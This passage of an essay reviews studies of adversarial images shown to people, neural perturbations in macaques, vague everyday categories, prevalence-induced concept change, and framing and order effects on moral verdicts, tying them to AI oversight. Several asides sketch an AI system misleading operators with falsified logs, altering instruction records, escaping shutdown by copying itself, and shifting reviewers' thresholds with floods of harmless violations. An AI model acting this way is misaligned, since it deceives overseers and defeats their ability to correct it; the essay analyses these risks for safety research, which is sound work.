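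Gaziv and colleagues call these short routes between categories "wormholes". They don't claim that every picture has a wormhole to every category, and a success rate of 60% suggests that some don't exist or that the search didn't find them.

The experiment comes much closer to meeting Wichmann and Geirhos's challenge with the banana photograph than the work on standard networks did. It used central vision, a long enough exposure and prescribed wrong labels. But its perturbation budget was about eight times the L2 norm allowed by the challenge's limit of 0.01 per value.

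### Is the viewer wrong, or has the picture changed?

Gaziv and colleagues count a report as an error when it differs from the label of the starting photograph, and by that measure about nine in ten reports were wrong. This measure is valid only if a picture of a dog still shows a dog after a perturbation of 30. The test with random noise can't establish that, because random noise spreads the change across all 150,528 values and almost never draws anything. An L2 budget of 30 is also enough to change every value in a patch of 69 by 69 pixels, nearly a tenth of the picture, by a quarter of the full scale, and someone could paint a small cat's face with that. The search wasn't confined to one patch, but it could also draw parts of another animal.

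**The same person's view with more time** leads to a different answer. The supplement describes a test with exposures from 17 to 800 milliseconds, at a budget of 20 instead of 30. Between 100 and 800 milliseconds, the share of reports that named a category other than the original barely changed. Elsayed and colleagues had argued that their pictures kept their true class because unhurried viewers still named it. By the same reasoning, this result suggests that the class had changed, or at least that subjects did not err because they were rushed. But 800 milliseconds is still a short look, and someone who studied a picture for a minute might notice what remains of the dog.

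**Agreement with other people** also favours the viewer who no longer names the original category. If 90% of reports name something else, then on most pictures the majority can't be naming the original. Where most people see the prescribed animal, the person who still answers "dog" disagrees with the majority. This standard can't settle individual cases, because the published averages don't show how well people agreed on each picture, and some pictures had as few as two viewers.

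For **the fully informed view**, the answer depends on what the viewer was trying to judge. Suppose a subject sees the original dog and learns that a program altered it to look like a cat. The subject might reasonably still say "cat" if asked which category best describes the altered picture, but would say "dog" and admit to having been misled if asked which animal stood in front of the camera. Gaziv and colleagues asked the first question, and nobody has tested how telling subjects about the alteration would change their answers.

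Most plausibly, many of these pictures had become, at least in part, pictures of another animal, and people described them correctly. The result is therefore weak evidence that people misapply the concept of a dog, but good evidence that a small, well-chosen change to an image can control what they report. An operator reads an AI system's log to learn what the system did, much as someone might look at a photograph to learn what stood in front of the camera. If the system behaved badly but its log describes good conduct, the operator will be misled even if they read the log correctly.

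### Images that divide people

The results so far are averages over many viewers. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for pictures, mainly of handwritten digits, on which individuals differ. An image generator kept each picture looking like handwriting while classifiers steered it towards the border between two readings. In one version, for example, one classifier pulled the picture towards "3" while another pulled it towards "7".

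After excluding 154 of 400 participants for failing attention checks, the researchers had 116,715 answers to 19,943 pictures. They counted a picture as a success if the two intended digits together drew at least 80% of the answers and each drew at least 10%. If the two digits reached 80% but one drew less than 10%, they called the outcome biased. On average, close to 80% of the pictures fell into one of these groups, so the search usually steered people toward the intended digits, though it often failed to split their answers between the two.

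The researchers next tried to steer particular people. Eighteen volunteers each judged 500 pictures in the laboratory, and the researchers used the answers to fit a separate network to each person. They then paired the volunteers and generated about 180 new pictures for each pair, using one person's network to push the picture towards one digit and the other person's network to push it towards another. The share of trials on which the two people chose different intended digits rose by about 3 percentage points over the first round. Among those trials, the share in which each person chose the digit intended for them, rather than the one intended for their partner, rose by about 12%.

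These gains are small, and the pictures have no original label, so a person who answers "3" where a partner answers "7" hasn't made a mistake. The experiment does show that a few hundred of a viewer's past answers contain enough information to shift that viewer's later answers in a chosen direction. The pictures were designed to be borderline, and Wei and colleagues did not try to make one chosen person misread a clear 3.

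### Shifting activity in visual cortex

Recordings from the brain measure sensitivity more directly than button presses do. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) developed a way to search for images that disturb the activity of neurons in primate visual systems. They found the neurons about as susceptible to adversarial perturbations as the units of existing robust networks. This contradicts the common belief that copying the brain's visual system would by itself produce an adversarially robust machine.

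In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) went on to control such activity in three macaques. They recorded from inferior temporal cortex, the last main stage of the brain's system for recognizing objects. On the first day, they measured responses to more than 10,000 photographs, typically at ten recording sites. Overnight, they fitted a robust network to those responses and used it to design perturbations for new photographs. On the second day, they showed the monkeys the new photographs with and without the perturbations.

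In one set of tests, the researchers tried to excite a single neural site without affecting its neighbours. At one site, clean photographs had produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, and the perturbed versions produced 514 on average. Activity at neighbouring sites changed little. The researchers describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible. The fitted network generally predicted stronger and more precise effects than the monkeys showed.

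The results establish that the visual system has a weak point partway through, but not whether later stages correct for it. They also do not prove that the monkeys saw something else, because the researchers did not ask them to identify the pictures. The researchers leave the effect on perception for later work, but suggest that many states of this brain region may correspond to the same perception. If so, a perturbation could push the neurons far outside their normal range without changing what the animal would report.

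### Where people and robust networks disagree

Robust networks and people differ substantially in how they sort pictures, despite the success of Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's targeted perturbations. Reznik and colleagues show this with 1,008 pictures built to make pairs of robust networks disagree. An evolutionary search adjusted an image generator's inputs until one network confidently classified the picture as one thing, such as "lion", and the other confidently classified it as another, such as "race car".

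Each of the four networks matched people's choices only 48.6 to 51.3% of the time on pictures made so that it and another network would disagree. The majority of the other viewers matched a person's choice 85.0 to 86.8% of the time on these pictures. When people said they were certain of their answer, the majority matched it about 93% of the time, but the networks did no better.

Part of this result follows from the design. The two networks give different answers for every picture, so each human answer agrees with exactly one of them, and average agreement across the four networks must be 50%. One network could still have agreed with people more often than the others. Reznik and colleagues checked this by using each network in turn to simulate human answers. A network with the same preferences as people would have matched their answers about 86 to 88% of the time, even on pictures made to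 target it. None of the four networks came close to that rate.

Seventeen other robust networks weren't used to make the pictures, so the design didn't determine how they would compare with people. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. This gap may somewhat overstate the general difference, because pictures chosen to confuse four robust networks may also confuse similarly built ones. Networks that did better on standard robustness tests didn't agree with people more often.

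Both sets of findings can hold because robust training controls a network's answers only near the training photographs, which for these networks meant within a change of at most 4/255 to any pixel value. Within that range, training rules out many of the labels that people would find absurd. It does not directly determine where the boundary between "lion" and "race car" should be among pictures far from any photograph. A robust network can therefore identify which changes make a dog look more like a cat and still place the boundary between lions and race cars differently from people.

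These results don't show that people are robust, because the search looked for pictures that split networks, not pictures that people would get wrong. If someone built pictures on which two people always gave opposite answers, any third judge choosing between the same two labels would agree with exactly one of them each time. Those two people would then average 50% agreement with the judge, as the networks did with people. When each of the four networks was tested on pictures made to divide the other three, its agreement with people rose to between 64.6 and 72.0%.

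### Searching through a stand-in

Nobody can run a direct gradient search on a brain, and estimating the gradient by questioning the person is impractical. Asking once about a slight change to each of the image's 150,528 values, at one answer a second, would take about 42 hours for each step of the search, and the answers would be far too noisy to show such small effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's searches took between 200 and 2,000 steps, depending on how large a change to the image was allowed.

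Searching on a network instead makes the perturbations somewhat less effective. They had to be about twice as large to change people's reports as often as they changed the output of a second robust network of the same type. This may mean that people are more robust, or only that the perturbations suited networks better. A simulation by Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues suggests how much precision can be lost by using a stand-in. They replaced the monkey with units from their own network, so the attacker's only disadvantage was having to learn how the network's features mapped onto those units. Even with about as many images as ImageNet contains, the perturbations were five times less precise than predicted.

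For this reason, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo describe their estimates as lower bounds. If one search moves 60% of reports to a chosen category, the best possible search with the same pictures, budget and viewing conditions must do at least as well, apart from sampling error. This is a bound on how many reports can be changed, and it is a bound on mistakes only if a reference verdict counts those reports as wrong. It does not apply to smaller budgets or to judgments about anything other than pictures.

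Failing to find a perturbation that changes people's reports doesn't show that none exists. If the researchers had used only the standard network, they would have found that perturbations with a budget of 30 hardly changed people's reports, and might have concluded that human vision is stable under perturbations of that size. Using the robust network, they found perturbations of the same size that changed nine in ten reports.

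## Illusions and disagreement over everyday categories

A search produced every image in the last two sections. People also misjudge things that nobody has optimized, and they disagree about how to apply ordinary words such as "furniture" and "blue". This evidence helps distinguish concepts that are unclear only in borderline cases from concepts that fail on clear cases.

### The ruler and the hollow mask

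The Müller-Lyer figure consists of two lines of equal length. One ends in arrowheads whose fins fold back over the line, and the other ends in fins that spread outwards. Most people see the line with the outward fins as longer, and it still looks longer after they have measured both lines and know they are equal. The hollow-mask illusion is similar. From a few steps away, the inside of a mask looks like an ordinary face bulging towards the viewer, even to someone who has put a hand into the hollow and knows its true shape.

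Although Wichmann and Geirhos don't count illusions as adversarial examples, illusions have a right answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, unlike most of the image experiments. By that standard, the appearance is wrong even though most viewers share it, and the considered belief is right.

Viewers reach the right belief about the figure because they can measure it with a ruler instead of relying on how it looks, and because they have a reason to do so. People who have never heard of the figure have no reason to measure it, and will probably believe what they see. An operator can likewise check whether an AI system shut down on command, but has no comparable way to check for manipulation. The feeling that one would recognize a corrigible system on sight is only an impression, and could be just as strong if one's judgments were wrong.

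### Is a bookend furniture?

Most everyday categories also have no measurement that settles what belongs in them. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave 30 students 540 pairs of an item and a category, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the item belonged, then repeated the questions about a month later. The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. They disagreed with each other about whether bookends are furniture, and often changed their minds between sessions.

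A separate group of 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category, on a scale up to 10. Only 2% of answers went against the majority for an item rated 9.42, compared with 47% for one rated 6.92. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries.

*Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, reports that the psychologist James Hampton found the same kind of borderline item. People narrowly accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and seaweed as a vegetable, and narrowly rejected sponges and tomatoes. The items formed a continuum with no obvious break between members and non-members. We would expect this if people compare each item with a typical member and say "yes" when the similarity passes a threshold. Hampton tested that idea on McCloskey and Glucksberg's data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*. The chance of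 a "yes" followed a threshold curve, with some systematic exceptions, which he traced partly to unfamiliar items and to associations unrelated to membership.

These categories don't look crisp in Christiano's sense, because no gap separates members from non-members. However, the researchers deliberately listed many doubtful items, so we can't use the lists to estimate how often people meet such items in ordinary life.

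Context can also move the boundary between categories. In 1973, the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of vessels that ranged from narrow to wide and asked them to name each one. When he told them to imagine that the vessel held food, they switched from "cup" to "bowl" at a narrower width. The same drawing could therefore get either name, depending on the context, and neither was a mistake.

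### Overestimated agreement

People disagree this much about whether bookends are furniture, yet "furniture" feels like a clear concept. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) offers part of an explanation. The researchers recruited 1,799 people online and assigned each of them one animal or one American politician. Someone assigned "finch" answered 36 questions, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. They answered each question twice, and each time they also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

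People repeated their own answer 88% of the time. The researchers then grouped people with similar answers, using a statistical model that keeps the number of groups small and adds one only if the differences are larger than inconsistent answering would produce. With about 100 people per word, this gave 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people were in the same group was about 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians. In a second experiment, 1,000 people said whether words such as "smart" applied to each animal or politician, and the numbers of groups were similar.

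People in different groups may still classify things the same way. Two people may disagree on whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still call the same birds finches. The 88% figure may also overstate how stable the answers are, because people gave both answers in one session and could have remembered the first.

People guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with them, whether the true figure was close to zero or as high as 80%. They raised their guesses only when the true figure was higher still. Even people whose answer almost nobody shared usually thought they were in the majority.

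This may help explain why a concept can seem clearer than it is. Disagreement is one of the few signs that a judgment might need checking, and people seem to expect too little of it. Two operators could both promise to reject any AI system that manipulates them, each assuming that the other means the same thing by "manipulates", and discover the difference only when they disagree about a case. But Marti and colleagues measured beliefs about agreement, not accuracy, and someone who overestimates how many people share their judgment may still be right.

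### When blue dots become rare

Where a person draws the boundary of a category can also shift without any change in the things being judged. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), students saw 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time for half a second each, and said whether each was blue. The colours ran from very purple to very blue. For the first 200 dots, half came from the blue end of the range. That share then fell in steps to 6% for some students and stayed at 50% for the others. The students who saw fewer blue dots began to call some in-between dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The other students' answers hardly changed.

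The researchers varied the experiment in six further studies. The numbers of people include the control groups.

| What changed | People | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Blue dots fell from 50% to 6% | 21 | "Blue" widened |
| The same, and students knew that blue dots would become less common | 39 | "Blue" widened |
| The same, and some students had instructions to answer consistently, with or without a cash prize | 91 | "Blue" widened in every group |
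| Blue dots fell to 6% gradually or in one step | 37 | "Blue" widened about equally |
| Blue dots rose from 6% to 50% | 22 | "Blue" narrowed |
| Threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% | 48 | "Threat" widened |
| Unethical research proposals fell from 33% to 4% | 84 | Students rejected more ambiguous proposals |

Levari and colleagues give the size of the effect as a coefficient in a statistical model, which doesn't translate directly into a percentage of dots but can be compared across groups in the study. The coefficient was 22.0 for students without special instructions, 27.8 for those told to answer consistently, and 15.3 for those who were also told that the five most consistent participants would win $10. Telling students to be consistent therefore didn't reduce the effect by itself. The effect was about 30% smaller in the group offered the prize than in the group without special instructions,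 and a larger or more certain reward might have reduced it further.

The ethics study comes closest to testing judgments about conduct. Students played members of a review board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. Several hundred other people had already rated proposals on whether researchers should be allowed to carry them out, and these ratings were used to class each proposal as ethical, ambiguous or unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it relieves itching when it actually causes itching, and record their reaction. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

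The paper's abstract calls these proposals "innocuous", but the detailed results concern ambiguous ones. A change in how people judged innocuous proposals would be a much more serious finding. In the dot studies too, the change came in the middle of the range, and students' answers about very blue and very purple dots stayed much the same.

### Why the line moves

Someone who only wanted to make as few errors as possible would move the line the other way. Let p be the share of dots from the blue end, and x what the viewer sees in half a second. Such a viewer should say "blue" only if

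P(x | blue) / P(x | not blue) > (1 − p)/p.

The right-hand side is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 15.7 when p is 0.06. In the second case, a dot that looks equally likely to have come from either end has a 94% chance of being from the purple end. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, confirmed that a small neural network trained to classify accurately behaves this way. When one category became rare, the network correctly classified all the items in the common category but only 61% of those in the rare one.

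People also behave this way if someone tells them after each answer whether it was right. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tested 51 people on coloured dots with and without such feedback. Answers were marked against a cut-off in the middle of the colour range. As blue dots became rare, the concept of blue widened without feedback, as before, but narrowed with it. In a pilot, the widening had an effect size of 0.6 standard deviations, and the narrowing was twice as large. An experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave a similar result, except that people who had feedback first showed no widening when it stopped.

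Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often, suspect they have become too strict, and compensate. People with feedback notice that most of their errors are false alarms, and become stricter.

A rival explanation is that people judge each dot by its position among those they have seen recently. A dot in the middle of the range is bluer than about half of the dots at the start, but bluer than 94% of them once blue dots are rare. People may make this comparison automatically, which would explain why instructions don't remove the effect. Albrecht and Spektor cite a later study by Levari in which the widening shrank or disappeared when the rare category's range was extended as it became rarer, as this explanation predicts. They also cite evidence against a purely automatic process. The effect appeared when people judged the size of women's bodies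 but not men's, which suggests that learned expectations play a part.

People may also see the colours as before and only use the word "blue" more freely. The 2025 conference abstract *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* offers some evidence against this. When 90% of the dots came from one category, people's ratings of how similar the colours looked also changed, even though nobody had to name a category.

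### Vague edges and firm verdicts

Suppose half the people asked whether a bookend is furniture say yes. Everyone may be wavering, because "furniture" is vague when applied to bookends. There may be two camps, each with a firm but different idea of furniture. Or half the people may have misread "bookend" as "bookcase", in which case only they have made a mistake. McCloskey and Glucksberg's second session helps to identify waverers, and Marti and colleagues looked for camps. Neither team had an answer key for counting errors.

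Levari and colleagues write that the concept changed "when it should not have", but they say that questions such as "Is this dot blue?" have no objectively correct answer. They can show that people departed from their own earlier standard. That is a mistake for students who were trying to be consistent, but it doesn't establish whether the earlier or the later answer was better.

People can be unsure whether bookends are furniture and still be certain that a chair is and a cucumber isn't. Getting them to change their answer about bookends would show nothing about adversarial robustness, because neither answer is wrong. An adversarial failure would require getting people to misjudge a clear case, such as by presenting a cucumber in a way that makes them accept it as furniture without changing the cucumber itself. Similarly, an AI system that finishes saving a file before it obeys a shutdown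 command is a borderline case of corrigibility, while one that copies itself to another server to escape the shutdown is clearly not corrigible. The worrying case would be a report that gets operators to accept the second system as corrigible.

Of these experiments, Lyu and colleagues' come closest to showing such a failure. People who received feedback sometimes rejected even the clearest targets when targets were rare. This may be partly carelessness, since 12 of the 51 people in the dot experiment gave erratic answers, but people also responded faster when targets were rare. An operator who reviews thousands of harmless logs could approve a blatant violation in the same way, even with a good concept of what a violation is.

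Levari and colleagues found that when blue dots became more common, students stopped calling some in-between dots blue. A system that controls what its operator sees could also use a similar effect, by filling its logs with glaring but harmless violations so that the operator comes to regard borderline ones as acceptable. In the experiments, judgments changed only for cases in the middle of the range, over at most 1,000 judgments in a single session. None of the experiments tested whether someone who kept choosing the next case could gradually change how people judge a clear one.

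## Experiments on moral judgment

Levari and colleagues led students to reject ambiguous research proposals more often by changing which other proposals they saw. Other psychologists have kept the cases the same and changed only their wording, their order or the smell of the room. If a person's moral verdict changes as a result, they have responded to something most people would call morally irrelevant.

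Experiments on moral judgment can detect errors without an answer key by comparing the verdicts a person would give under two descriptions of the same case. The case deserves the same verdict under both, so anyone who would approve of it under one description and condemn it under the other must be wrong at least once. The comparison doesn't show which verdict is wrong, and it works only if the two descriptions really are equivalent.

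### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Participants imagined a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between programme A, which would save 200 people, and programme B, which had a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 and a 2/3 probability of saving nobody. A second group, given the same scenario, chose between programme C, under which 400 people would die, and programme D, under which there was a 1/3 probability that nobody would die and a 2/3 probability that all 600 would.

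Programme C is the same as A, since saving 200 of 600 people leaves 400 to die, and D is the same as B. On average, 200 people survive under each programme. A person may reasonably prefer the certain outcome or the gamble, but should prefer the same one in both versions. However, 72% of the first group chose A and only 22% of the second group chose C, as McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) recount in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

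Tversky and Kahneman compare framing to the way a change of viewpoint alters how things look. Anyone can check that the two versions match by subtracting 200 from 600, just as anyone can measure the Müller-Lyer lines. But each person saw only one version, so nothing prompted them to check.

*Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (Petrinovich and O'Neill, 1996) studied the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen and someone can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. People were more likely to agree with pulling the lever when the question described that choice as saving the five than when it described it as killing the one. Demaree-Cotton (2014) points out in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* that people knew in both versions that five would live and one would die. The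 order of the dilemmas also affected the answers in one series of problems, but had no major effect in two others. Petrinovich and O'Neill concluded that such effects were not always large and did not always appear.

### Professional philosophers

Some philosophers have argued that ordinary people's mistakes on these dilemmas don't discredit trained philosophers' judgments. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this the expertise defence. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested it by giving the same dilemmas in different orders to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The study included about 280 philosophers, according to Cushman and Greene (2011).

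One pair of dilemmas was Switch, the lever case, and Push, in which the only way to save the five is to shove a heavy man into the trolley's path. The two actions were rated equally good or bad by 70% of people who saw cases like Push first, compared with 54% of those who saw cases like Switch first. The effect of order was about the same size in all three groups.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes how this happens in his blog post *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012). People who see Push first condemn it and then condemn Switch because it seems similar, whereas those who see Switch first tend to accept it but don't then accept Push.

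The philosophers' answers to a final question also differed with the order of the cases, even though they had all read every case by then. The question concerned the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The doctrine would justify condemning Push but not Switch. Among philosophers who had seen Switch first, 62% supported the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. When the order of a second pair of dilemmas worked in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Learning could explain the change in verdicts on the cases, since the first case may draw attention to a consideration that matters in the second. It explains the answers to the final question less well, because the philosophers had the same information and the order alone seems to have made the difference. Schwitzgebel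 suspects that many of them chose a principle to fit verdicts they had already given.

The effect on the doctrine did not appear in a larger study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015). In that study, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing the other case first. But only 66 of the philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one. The evidence that order affects principles is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it affects verdicts on cases.

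The later study had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They rated actions from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 meaning neither. Switch averaged 3.2 (mildly good) when it came first and 4.2 (very slightly bad) when it came second. Push averaged 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second.

Participants also judged versions of the disease problem. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of people dying, compared with 32% when they were worded in terms of people being saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

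Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways of describing the case. These participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and typically spent 98 seconds on the first trolley case, compared with 49 for the other participants. The order and framing effects were no smaller in this group, or among philosophers who knew these puzzles, claimed expertise on them or said they already had a stable opinion. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases equally when Switch came first, and 56% did when the other case came first. That subgroup had only 99 people, so this doesn't show that specialists are more affected by order than other philosophers.

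This test comes closest to using the same person's view with more time as the reference verdict, but participants got less than a minute extra. Nobody told them how order affects people, either. When a reader of the blog post suggested doing so and letting philosophers revise their answers, Schwitzgebel replied that this might reduce the effect, or might strengthen it if the effect comes from people's wish to be consistent.

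A more basic objection to the disease problem, from the psychologist David Mandel, is that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die". On that reading the two certain options aren't equivalent, and it can be rational to choose the first and reject the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts presumably know the numbers are meant to be exact. They also point out that each participant then judged a second problem with the opposite wording, and that these second answers moved towards the ones people gave under the first wording. If people were only interpreting the sentences in front of them, the earlier wording should not have mattered. So Mandel's reading can't explain everything, although it could still account for part of the gap on the first problem.

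### How many verdicts does a frame change?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that we shouldn't trust moral intuitions without independent support, because framing affects them. Demaree-Cotton accepts that a judgment is unreliable if it is likely enough to be wrong, but denies that the experiments show moral intuitions are that likely to be wrong. She collected studies that reported how many people gave a particular verdict under each of two frames.

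In one experiment, by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man sells a car that he knows may have a serious defect, and lies about it to the buyer. Participants rated his conduct when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse than the lie to the stranger, compared with 66% when the friend came first. Demaree-Cotton infers that order determined the verdict for 22% of people, leaving 78% unaffected. Averaging over the significant effects she found, she estimates that about 80% of verdicts would have stayed the same under the other frame, with figures for single experiments ranging from 60% to 96%.

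Her method gives the highest stability that the data allow. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of people who give a certain verdict under the two frames, and let m be the share whose verdict depends on the frame. Then

|p₁ − p₂| ≤ m ≤ min(p₁ + p₂, 2 − p₁ − p₂).

The gap between the two groups shows only the net change, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. For the dishonest car seller, between 22% and 46% of verdicts could depend on the order. For the disease problem, the range is 50% to 94%. Demaree-Cotton assumes that each frame moves people in only one direction. This is plausible when one wording makes an option sound better, but experiments that show each person a single frame can't confirm it.

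McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, object to the inference for a similar reason, which is that a difference between groups doesn't show how likely a frame is to determine a particular person's judgment. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers have to show both frames to the same people to measure that likelihood accurately. The drawback of this design is that a person who sees both versions may notice that they match.

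McDonald and colleagues also combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in all, that described the same situation in terms of either good or bad outcomes. Where each person saw only one version, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. The pattern of results suggested that small studies with weak effects had gone unpublished, and many published results fell suspiciously close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Filling in 93 presumed missing results lowered the estimate to 0.22.

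To compare these figures with Demaree-Cotton's, suppose that people's leanings follow a normal curve and that opinion is about evenly split. The uncorrected effect of 0.50 then means that roughly 60% choose an option under one frame and 40% under the other. That gap of about 20 points is almost exactly what Demaree-Cotton found. The corrected effect of 0.22 means a gap of about 9 points. The two sides agree more about the size of the average effect than about what to conclude from it.

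Demaree-Cotton and McDonald and colleagues also disagree about what counts as a moral judgment. Demaree-Cotton leaves out the disease problem because it asks which programme people favour, not which is morally right. In McDonald and colleagues' main comparison of scenarios, about 85% of the results came from the disease problem or modified versions of it, so their average mostly reflects that problem. They found a somewhat smaller effect in the other scenarios. They found no significant difference between scenarios with and without lives at stake, but only 25 results came from scenarios without lives at stake.

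Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing may change how strongly people hold an intuition even when it doesn't change which intuition they have. Counting changed verdicts can miss this effect. After reading a carefully worded report, an operator might still think that an AI system behaved badly but no longer feel strongly enough to shut it down.

### Defending the opposite answer

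In framing experiments, people don't know how they would have answered under the other wording. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, instead studied people who had just written down their answers. Participants rated their agreement with moral statements on a paper survey attached to a clipboard. Some statements were general principles, and others concerned current disputes, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic to fight crime.

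The survey used a magic trick to reverse some of the participants' answers. Some of the statements on the first page were printed on a slip of paper lightly attached to it. When participants turned to the second page, the slip stuck to a patch of glue on the back of the clipboard, exposing statements with the opposite meaning but leaving the participants' marks in place. Hall and colleagues then asked them to turn back to the first page and discuss their opinions.

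Of the 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one of two reversed statements as their own view. About half argued clearly for the opposite of their original position on at least one of them. The researchers call this choice blindness.

People's responses are compared with the answers they gave a few minutes earlier. This comparison shows that people misreported their earlier answers, but not that their new positions were morally wrong or that they would hold them for long. Some may have had no firm opinion, and others may have been reluctant to tell the experimenter that their own form looked wrong. Still, if people can give good reasons for a view they didn't choose, then having good reasons for a view doesn't prove that it is theirs. An operator who relies on an AI system to keep a record of earlier instructions might likewise miss a change the system made to the record, and even defend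 the altered version.

### Smells, bitter drinks and stable intuitions

Other experiments seemed to show that irrelevant sensations can change moral verdicts. Psychologists reported that people judged wrongdoing more harshly after smelling something foul or drinking something bitter, supposedly because they mistook their disgust for moral disapproval. If so, the harsher verdicts would be wrong by the standard of what the same people would say without the smell or taste.

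These results have not held up well. McDonald and colleagues report that Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined the available studies and found weaker effects than many moral psychologists claim. The average effect was small, and it disappeared when Landy and Goodwin corrected for unpublished results. Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) then repeated an influential experiment with bitter and sweet drinks that had originally included 57 participants. They tested more than a thousand people at 11 sites and found no reliable difference in how harshly they judged.

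The philosopher Joshua Knobe argues in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (2021) that later, larger studies of people's intuitions about philosophical cases mostly found the same patterns across populations and circumstances. Early experiments had suggested that these intuitions vary with culture, gender and trivial features of the situation. A related proposal on the Experimental Philosophy Blog is that framing effects are real, but arise because people may have several stable intuitions that contradict each other, not because their judgments shift at random in response to many small influences. For example, a person may firmly believe both that five deaths are worse than one and that killing is forbidden, and the wording then affects which belief decides the case.

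This account fits the evidence better than the idea that moral judgment is mostly noise, because the effects of wording and order replicate while the disgust effects mostly don't. But this doesn't show that moral judgment is adversarially robust. Smells and room decor are more like random noise than like inputs found by an adversarial search, and in the image experiments people withstood random noise but not optimized perturbations of the same size.

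Stability across populations could even help an attacker, because predictable reactions make people easier to model, whether or not their verdicts are right. If people everywhere have the same conflicting intuitions, an attacker can test wordings on volunteers to find one that favours a particular intuition, then transfer the attack to an operator who was never in the test.

### Advice from a chatbot

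Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) studied a more direct influence in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. They repeatedly asked an early version of ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five, and received arguments both for and against. Participants then read one of these answers before judging a trolley dilemma. They found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading an argument for it than after reading one against it, even when they knew the advice came from a chatbot. Most said they would have given the same verdict without the advice, but some of them must have been mistaken.

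The change of verdict is not in itself a mistake, because an argument can be a good reason to change one's mind and trolley dilemmas have no agreed answer. The right comparison is with what the same person would have said after the opposite advice, since the advice was assigned at random. People's beliefs about how much the advice influenced them are easier to check, because the difference between the groups measures that influence. An operator who underestimates such influence has less reason to seek a second opinion.

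The experiment provides little evidence about what current systems can do. The researchers didn't optimize the arguments for their effect on readers, and the chatbot had no stake in the verdict. The participants read one short piece of advice and couldn't reply to it. Someone who talks to an AI system for weeks gives it far more information about which arguments work on them, but also has more chances to notice that its advice is inconsistent.

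### Dilemmas and clear wrongs

Most of these experiments used dilemmas, where people can see serious reasons on both sides. A small influence may decide such cases, much as it decided which of two nearly identical pictures looked more like a cat. Demaree-Cotton expects framing to matter less for everyday moral issues on which people have strong opinions. Outside morality, researchers have found that framing effects shrink or disappear when people have strong attitudes, are personally involved, or are judging something extremely bad rather than somewhat bad. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges that this still needs to be tested directly in moral cases.

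The order effects in these experiments give some support to her view, because they made acceptable actions look wrong much more easily than the reverse. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, argue that order changes verdicts only on actions that people normally accept, and only when an action they reject comes immediately before. In their experiment, the share who said that the lever should not be pulled rose from 32% to 68% when the dilemmas began with the least acceptable action instead of the most acceptable one. The share who said that the man should not be pushed was 80% in one order and 76% in the other. With 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's much larger sample did show one for Push, but the average fell from 5.5 to 5.2, which is still on the "bad" side of the scale.

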